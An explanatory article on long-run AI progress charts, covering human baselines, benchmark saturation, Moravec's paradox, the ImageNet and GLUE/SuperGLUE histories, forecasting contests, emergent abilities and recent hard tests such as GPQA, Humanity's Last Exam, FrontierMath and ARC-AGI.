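# Long-run AI progress trends: hard benchmarks compared with tasks that are hard for people

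## What progress charts measure, and two meanings of a hard task

Charts of AI progress plot how well AI systems perform a set of tasks against their release dates. Researchers use the charts to compare systems and estimate how fast the field is moving, and many people use them to make forecasts. Almost every chart uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A familiar example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures. An image classifier names what each picture shows, and its score is the share it gets right. The points that attract the most attention are those for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date.

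AI models are usually tested inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during the test. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) liken crediting the model for a better harness to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner parts secret and testing the model alone reveals little about what users will encounter. Each point on a progress chart therefore represents a model plus a harness, even if the label names only the model.

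### Whose performance counts as human

Many charts have a horizontal line marked "human". This line is the human baseline, which is the score or time taken by a particular group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and reporting the percentage of them that the system outperforms. On a chemistry test, a system could beat most of that sample and still score lower than every working chemist. If the line is marked only "human", readers can't tell whether the system was compared with a general sample of adults or with chemists.

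The human baseline also depends on how researchers treat their participants and combine their answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of comparisons between humans and models in natural language understanding (NLU), calls for better training and pay for the people who set the baseline, and for a clear account of how researchers combined their answers into one figure. That last step can change the baseline considerably. Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%, but if researchers take the majority answer on each question, the group scores 94%. A model that scores 85% is "superhuman" by the first figure but clearly below human level by the second. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities,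 asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how the developers recruited them, and where the human test differed from the AI one.

The human line also rises when people are given more time, even if the machine hasn't changed. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but many can do it with paper and fifteen minutes.

Context is harder to equalise. Someone who has worked on a project for a year knows things about it that nobody has written down, and test designers usually remove the need for such knowledge. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, quotes the designers of one set of software tasks as saying that their instructions are meant to be unambiguous and to need little background, whereas most real engineering work depends on earlier context that is hard to describe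 briefly. People who take such a test lack an advantage they would have in their own jobs, so "human level" on it means the level of a capable newcomer.

### Saturation and the three vertical axes

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of ImageNet, where the best system reached 91% in 2021 and the top score rose by 0.1 percentage points the following year. Models can pass the human baseline before a benchmark is saturated. On a test of questions about images, the best model at the time scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%, which left plenty of room for better models to score higher.

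A test's ceiling can be below 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, ranging from 2% of one mathematics set to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If the answer key is wrong, a solver who answers correctly still loses marks. The floor can also be above zero, since random guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%.

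In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure how saturated a benchmark is. They take the five best models, subtract the fifth score from the first, and divide by the expected standard error of that difference to get R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the difference is small relative to its error and near 0 when it is large. When computing the error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large tests do not dominate the comparison. For a test with 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%, the expected error is about 7.5 percentage points and the index is 0.93.

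Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The share was 43% among benchmarks released within the past two years and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

The index can be high for a test that is far too hard as well as for one that is far too easy, because neither test can rank the models. If the best model scores 3% and the fifth scores 1% on the same 400 questions, the index is still 0.81, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. They use a separate term, stagnation, for scores that cluster well below the ceiling, and they warn that such a test may begin to separate models again after developers change how they build them.

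Percentage scores are easy to read, but their main weakness as a vertical axis is that each benchmark measures only a narrow band of ability, and 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on another. Second Thoughts illustrates this with speech recognition. Someone looking at the speech-recognition curve in 2013 might have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have learned from it that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

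Another kind of chart puts latent ability on the vertical axis. This is a single number for how capable a model is, inferred from many scores. Researchers estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. An old model and a new one can then share a scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The zero point and the unit are conventions. In the model used by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On their scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, but these figures mean little except in relation to others on the scale. The research institute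 Epoch AI has published a rescaled version since October 2025 as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The remaining choice is human working time. Researchers time skilled people on each task and use that time as a measure of its difficulty. The time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR introduced in March 2025, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Hours, unlike ability points, have a meaning outside the test. But this method relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for a machine, and there are clear exceptions. According to Second Thoughts, the best models of early 2025 completed about half of the software tasks that take an expert 50 minutes, but models of that period failed nearly all the visual puzzles in a test named ARC-AGI-2, which people often solve in a few minutes.

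### Hard for people, hard for machines

A task can be hard for people, meaning that few can do it or that it takes them a long time, or hard for machines, meaning that the best AI systems of the day fail at it. Some tasks are much harder in one sense than in the other. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled that laboratories in the early 1970s attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs that did pure reasoning worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but programs that controlled robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often did worse than a six-month-old child. By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could reliably move the pieces.

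This is Moravec's paradox. His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very well, and nobody admires the skill because everybody has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and people are rather bad at it, especially arithmetic. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after several years of work by hand, and the digits after the 527th were wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits within a few months. Moravec (2000) explains in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that a person doing sums by hand uses billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, while a computer uses as few switching operations as it can. Early computers looked powerful because people compared them with human brains at arithmetic, the task brains do worst.

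*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) adds that the paradox surprises people partly because they judge how hard a task is by how much individuals differ at it. Mathematics seems hard because mathematicians differ enormously in what they produce, while outlining the cats in a photograph seems easy because nearly everyone can do it. Yet computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s and did not match people at outlining objects until the 2010s. Erdil also considers a skill's age alone a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is an old skill, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks a skill resists automation when it is old and has also been under strong natural selection.

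Others doubt that there is any pattern to explain. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind because they find them uninteresting. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, and among those an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty is bound to appear. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of a problem that would stay hard until deep learning transformed it around 2012. He also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for computers, because the reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed domains with fixed rules,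 such as chess.

The objection counts against using the paradox to make forecasts. The paradox gives no reason to expect that robots will stay clumsy, or that machines will master a task early because people struggle with it. The objection does not refute a weaker claim, which is the one readers of progress charts need. How hard a task is for people is an unreliable measure of how hard it is for a given generation of machines. Recent tests support this claim. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that most of the frontier models it covers, all of which can process images as well as text, scored well below the average three-year-old on basic visual tasks. When asked to follow one line through a tangle, they often switched to another line where the two crossed. *KidVis* (2026) found a large gap between 20 such models and children aged six and seven. The United Nations University (UNU) compares two results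 in its summary of the evidence: a Google system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. All of these figures describe the models available to the researchers at the time, and the history of computer vision gives reason not to treat them as permanent.

### One steady rise on two benchmarks

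The link between ability and score usually takes the form of an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues use the logistic function:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Difficulty means difficulty for machines, since the researchers estimate it from the scores of AI models alone. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The slope a sets how sharply the success rate rises around that point as ability increases. It is large when the tasks in a benchmark are about equally difficult and small when they range from easy to very difficult.

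In this example, the slope is 1.5, and the best model's ability starts at 2 and gains exactly one unit a year. The two benchmarks have difficulties of 2 and 6. After one year, ability is 3, so the exponent for the harder benchmark is 1.5 × (6 − 3) = 4.5. Since exp(4.5) is about 90, the success rate is about 1/(1 + 90), or 1.1%. The other values are calculated the same way.

| Year | Ability | Score, difficulty 2 | Score, difficulty 6 |
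|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 82% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 95% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 99% | 18% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 50% |

AI improves at a steady pace throughout these four years. On the easier test's chart, it masters the task in two years and then seems to stop improving. On the harder test's chart, it fails almost completely for two years and then improves sharply, so someone who saw only that chart would probably ask what breakthrough had occurred in the fourth year.

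In principle, the early scores on the harder test already show the trend, because the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by the same factor each year, exp(1.5), or about 4.5. But if the test has 50 questions, the expected number of correct answers is only 0.1 at the start, 0.5 after one year and 2.4 after two, so one lucky guess or one faulty question can hide the trend. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with their own estimates. The newest benchmarks have few high scores and most of their data lie on the flat part of the curve, so the fit probably makes these tests look harder than they are. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work that found forecasts of model performance are especially poor before the steep part begins.

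Even an exact low score would not show when a model will reach 50%. A score of 1.1% determines only the product of the slope and the gap between difficulty and ability. If the slope is 1.5, the gap is three units, and a model improving by one unit a year reaches 50% in three years. If the slope is 0.5, the gap is nine units and the model takes nine years. The calculation also assumes that one number captures what a model can do, which Ho and colleagues accept for simplicity while saying that it is not strictly true. If a task depends on some skill that is not improving along with the rest, its curve could stay flat indefinitely, and for a long time it would look just like the curve for the harder test in the table.

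## 2010–2022: image and language tests pass the human line

The first famous chart of this kind came from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. The contest gave every team the same training pictures, about 1.2 million in 1,000 categories, and scored the programs on separate test pictures. Each test picture had one official label, but many showed several things, so a program could name five categories and earned the point if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of pictures on which all five guesses missed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winners up to 2014, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the program that won in 2015.

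| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

Progress sped up in 2012 with AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto that used many layers to learn from the training pictures which visual features matter. Earlier teams had mostly designed those features by hand. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the best result would not have improved. A straight line through the first two results would have put the error at 5% in about 2020, but it reached that level in 2015. More teams entered in 2013 than in the previous three years combined,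 and the vast majority used deep networks.

The last two columns also show different trends after 2012. No later gain in points matched that year's, and a chart of accuracy seems to level off. But the share of remaining errors eliminated was larger in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012.

### Four dates for passing human level

The human error rate usually quoted for ImageNet, about 5%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The first annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same pictures was 6.8%. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, then labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the correct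 category in the list.

People and GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors. ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds of dog, and confusing similar species and breeds accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, while the annotator made no errors of that kind.

Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon beat the best programs only with significant effort, expertise and time. Five months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than a human's on this test. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, while the human's error rate of 5.1%, measured on 1,500 pictures, has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. The program's lead could therefore easily have been due to which pictures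 the annotator happened to get. The paper also cautioned that the result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since programs still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects.

A different human baseline would have moved the date by years. The 2013 winner was already slightly better than the second annotator. At least one of the two annotators was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 pictures they both labelled, and no contest winner had a lower error until 2017, when the network in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reached 2.25%. These dates are rough, because 2.4% of 204 pictures is only five pictures. By 2017 the contest had little left to measure, and the organisers retired its classification track, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

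Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, made a more careful comparison and found that programs caught up with people later still. They objected to the scoring rule as well as to the choice of people. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program allowed five guesses could be sure of scoring on any turtle it recognised by naming all five. They allowed one guess per picture and accepted any correct label. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, with a 400-page guide to the categories and advice from a dog-show judge, and then labelled 2,000 pictures. On pictures from the original test, their accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, 3 to 9 percentage points above the programs of early 2015. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person was right more than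 99% of the time and the best model 95%.

Programs passed "human level" on ImageNet in 2013, 2015, 2017 or 2020, depending on which people they were compared with and how the answers were scored. The evidence is best for 2020, though that comparison used five researchers who chose to spend months on the task and are not typical of people in general.

### The rebuilt test set

By 2019 researchers had been tuning programs against the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores no longer reflected the programs' ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They used the same website, a similar period and the original instructions for crowd workers. Every model did worse on the new pictures, with single-guess accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points. The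 best model fell from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five, and the five-guess drop was equal to about five years of progress.

If the models had adapted to the old pictures, the later ones should have lost more, since their designers had had longer to tune them. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The two scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

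The slope is greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. AlexNet scored 12.5 points lower on the new test, and the best model of 2018 scored 10.7 points lower. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and found that using only the easiest candidates restored the original scores almost exactly. The year-to-year improvement on the chart was real, but whether a model stood above or below a human line depended on details of how someone had cleaned the data.

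It took longer to work out why the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets. They recorded what share of crowd workers agreed that each picture fitted its label, and chose new pictures with the same shares as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in that step. With ten workers per picture, the share is a noisy measurement. The pool of candidates held more poor pictures than the finished ImageNet did, so a candidate approved by seven workers out of ten was more likely to have been overrated by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score. When they asked 40 workers about each picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point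 drop remained unexplained.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point to another cause of the gap between the two sets. A larger share of the new pictures contain several objects that ImageNet has labels for, but each picture has only one official label, and a model is marked wrong if it names a different object. When they gave 315 models as many guesses as each picture had valid labels, the gap shrank substantially.

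Neither explanation rules out a weakness in the models. When Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label, all the models still lost 5 to 8 points on the new pictures, while none of the five trained people changed by more than one point. Most likely, the new pictures were a little harder, and trained people could handle the difference but the models could not.

### What the labels were worth

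ImageNet's labels were a weak point. Crowd workers had originally confirmed or rejected a proposed label for each picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for nearly 40% of the pictures, workers chose some other label at least as often as the official one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected better labels and rescored recent models. The models' gains over their predecessors were substantially smaller than on the old labels, so part of the late improvement on ImageNet came from models fitting quirks of the labelling procedure.

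Volkov, Kisel and colleagues made the most thorough correction of ImageNet's labels in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), checking all 50,000 images that researchers normally use for scoring. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. With the corrected labels, the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels and scored highest in the comparison, stayed at 91.4%.

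By their counts, 4,150 of the pictures that contain at least one listed category had a wrong original label. EVA-02 agreed with the original labels so often that it must have repeated the mistake on at least a third of those pictures. The training pictures were labelled by the same process, so a model can learn its errors from them. The plateau near 91% that the AI Index recorded in 2021 and 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how accurately those models recognised images.

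Researchers can make this problem worse when they build a harder test from pictures that models get wrong, because a wrong label is one of the most common reasons for a model to "fail". *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language tests went through the same sequence much faster. In April 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, which averages the scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable. Google's BERT model scored 80.5 that October. GLUE had no overall human score until 2019, when Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman gave crowd workers short instructions and a few practice examples and took the majority answer of five people. Their estimate was 87.1, which they called conservative. By early July 2019 the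 XLNet model had scored 88.4, about fifteen months after the test was released and weeks after the human estimate was published.

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen were already testing what such scores meant, using pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT did well on the GLUE task that tests this kind of judgment, but on many types of these pairs it almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. It had apparently learned to answer yes when the sentences shared words, which was correct often enough in the benchmark to earn a high score.

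Wang and colleagues released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. They chose eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and on which BERT still fell far behind people. The best model in their paper scored 71.5, and people scored 89.8. Google's T5 reached 88.9 in October 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021 with 90.3. DeBERTa's developers said the model was by no means at a human level of language understanding, because people can perform a new task with little or no demonstration.

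On SuperGLUE, models covered 95% of the distance to the human score in five months, then took another fifteen months to gain the last point. They took longer to pass the human score on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. The common claim that SuperGLUE fell faster is fair if "fell" means that little room for improvement remained.

### Many benchmarks on one chart

In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues put several of these histories on a single chart. They were introducing Dynabench, a platform on which people keep writing new questions that defeat the current models, and they wanted to show how quickly fixed tests wear out. Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of Contextual AI, a company that builds AI products for businesses. For each benchmark they take the best score in the paper that introduced it as the start and convert every later score like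 this:

rescaled score = (score − human) / |start − human|

The scale sets the starting score at −1 and the human score at 0. On SuperGLUE, those two scores are 18.3 points apart. T5 scored 0.9 points below the human score, which puts it at −0.9 / 18.3, or −0.05, on this scale. DeBERTa is at +0.03.

The chart makes it easier to compare the speed of progress on different tests than separate percentage charts do. Scores on tests from before the deep-learning era, such as recognising handwritten digits, took many years to rise from −1 to 0, while the lines for later tests are nearly vertical. In the 2023 edition, models were still well short of the human score only on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because models did badly on them.

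The rescaling also uses the human baseline to place the points, so any weakness in that baseline affects the whole curve. For the ImageNet winners, with 2010 as the start, a human error of 5.1% puts AlexNet at −0.49 in 2012, and the line reaches zero in 2015. With a human error of 12.0%, AlexNet is at −0.27 and the line reaches zero in 2013. The steepness also depends on the starting score. If the human score is 90, a benchmark that starts at 85 reaches the human line after a gain of five points, while one that starts at 20 needs seventy. When a benchmark comes out just before a better kind of model, its line rises steeply partly because its designers measured the starting score with the older kind. The chart also doesn't show that models were usually trained for the specific task in the earlier years and often saw only a handful of examples in the later ones.

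Kiela and colleagues plotted well-known benchmarks, which are well known partly because models made progress on them. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Simon Ott and colleagues collected results for a wider set of 3,765 vision and language benchmarks. Scores on a large fraction rose quickly towards the ceiling, but many other benchmarks never came into regular use, and some showed no improvement for years and then improved suddenly.

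A flat line in such records may reflect saturation or stagnation, or it may only mean that researchers stopped submitting results. Only stagnation is evidence of a limit on what AI can do, and recognising it requires knowledge of the individual test. Publishers of charts also tend to leave out flat lines. The 2023 AI Index examined more than 50 benchmarks, found minimal progress that year on most of them, and so left some out of the report, according to Stanford HAI. A reader who sees only the selected curves will overestimate how often benchmark scores rise steeply and won't learn how long the others stayed flat before rising.

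### Two early tests of forecasting

In the spring of 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach a series of milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the 352 replies. One question mentioned that DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol that March, before the survey went out, and asked when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as a human professional plays. Grace and colleagues put that at perhaps 50,000 games for Lee and a hundred million for AlphaGo. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034, so the forecast date hasn't arrived. AlphaGo Zero, the much stronger successor of 2017, still played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. The forecast is often retold as a prediction that Go itself was more than a decade away,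 but because the question limited the program's practice games, the answer can't show that the experts were too slow.

Forecasts for the other milestones varied in accuracy. The median respondent expected programs to write simple algorithms in Python in about 2024 and good high-school essays in 2026. Language models could do the first by 2021 and, by most accounts, the second by the end of 2022. The forecast of early 2020 for poker at the level of the World Series was about right, as a program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, but no robot could do it then. Someone who knew about Moravec's paradox could have guessed that the laundry forecast was too early, but probably not by how much.

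These are medians of widely scattered answers, and the wording of the question mattered a great deal. The median answer was 45 years when respondents were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years when they were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so it is hard to treat either date as the field's considered opinion.

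Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches statistics at Berkeley, had the forecasting company Hypermind run a contest with cash prizes to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June 2022 and in the three following years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects from law to physics.

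| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best score on MATH at the time of the forecast was about 7%. Forecasters did not expect it to reach 52% until 2025, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that even this forecast surprised him and seemed too optimistic. The MMLU result was already above the 63.4% they had forecast for mid-2023. Progress was slower than they had predicted on one benchmark, which measures whether a classifier still works on pictures altered to fool it.

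The missed forecast on MATH is the instructive one because the reasons for it can be examined. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in 2021, they found that larger models scored only slightly better than smaller ones. Extending that trend, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to score 40%, far more than anyone could build. The trend still looked sound in April 2022, when Google's PaLM, among the largest models of its day with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. The forecast of 12.7% seemed about right.

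In late June, Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematical notation. It wrote out its working before answering and scored 33.6%. When the researchers had it attempt each problem many times and kept the most common answer, the score rose to 50.3%. The forecasters had a reasonable trend for the gains from adding parameters, but Minerva had no more parameters than PaLM, and its gain came from two other methods that had hardly been tried on this test. A score of 7% is also on the flat part of the logistic curve, where it is hard to predict how steep the next part will be.

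Timing made the miss look worse. If Google had published a week later, the forecasters would have come much closer on MATH for 2022 and been badly wrong for 2023. One paper can determine the score on a fixed date, so a single year's result is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Scores on two benchmarks beat their forecasts by a wide margin in the same year, which is somewhat stronger evidence, though both results came from the same general advance in language models.

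### Sudden jumps and how tests award points

In the same month as Minerva, Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One of their examples was arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The 13-billion-parameter version got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the 175-billion-parameter version got about 80% right.

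In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jump often comes from how the test awards points. For example, a test might require a ten-symbol answer and give credit only if all ten symbols are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

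| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column stays close to zero for a long time and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3-family models on arithmetic by counting how many digits were wrong, and the sharp jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but used many more questions, the smaller models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough rule.

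This explains many of the published jumps convincingly, and it means that anyone tracking a hard test can look for partial credit before deciding that models aren't improving. But the strict rule is often the one that matters, because an invoice with one wrong digit in the total is wrong, and a program that fails one of its steps doesn't run. For someone waiting to use the ability, it does arrive suddenly, even if the underlying skills were improving all along.

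The reply also works only if someone has found the right smooth measure before the jump, and finding it is much easier afterwards. On multiple-choice tests, for example, a 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's probability for the correct answer changes fairly predictably as models grow, but its score also depends on how much probability it puts on each wrong option, which is harder to predict. In another 2024 paper, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test results against how well models predict ordinary text. On some tests, including MMLU, performance stayed at the level of guessing until text prediction passed a certain point, then improved. This remained true when they used a smooth measure, so scoring rules can't explain those cases.

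Both sides were mainly arguing about the effects of making models larger. Minerva's score on MATH jumped without a larger model, and the forecasters could not have learned what Google was about to add to the model's training by giving PaLM's earlier answers partial credit.

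## 2023–2026: tests written to be hard, and how long they lasted

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, which left little room for higher scores. Test designers began looking for tasks that models would keep failing for years. Most asked specialists for difficult questions, but one well-known series of tests uses puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training.

### Questions for specialists

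David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were working towards a doctorate. A typical question describes a chain of chemical reactions and asks what it produces. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields averaged over half an hour per question, with free use of the web, and got 34%, nine points better than guessing.

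Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77%, while specialists OpenAI recruited scored 70%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94% in February 2026. The difference between the two Gemini scores could easily be due to chance, because with so few questions it has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

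The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its questions. One requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene script, and another requires knowing how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed that filter. The best model at launch scored about 9%. The exam has no human baseline, and anyone who took the whole exam would fail most subjects.

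"Humanity's Last Exam" said that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Whether they did depends on how the models were run. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% in July 2025 on the questions without pictures, but it ran several copies of the model at once and could search the web and run code. Without tools, the best models were still at about 40% at the end of the year, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026. Nobody knows how high a perfect solver would score. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the exam's official answers in chemistry and biology conflict with published research. Filtering out questions that models answered correctly makes this problem worse, as selecting failed pictures did for ImageNet-Hard.

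FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI released in July 2025, consists of 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians. Each has an answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and that is very hard to guess. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems unpublished. The best model solved about 5% at launch. No group of people has taken Tier 4, but in a 2025 contest on easier FrontierMath problems, teams that included mathematicians averaged 19% in four and a half hours.

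OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% on Tier 4 in January 2026. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected 43-problem edition. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its release.

### Puzzles that people find easy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas like objects, counting and symmetry. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around these tests,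 two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task.

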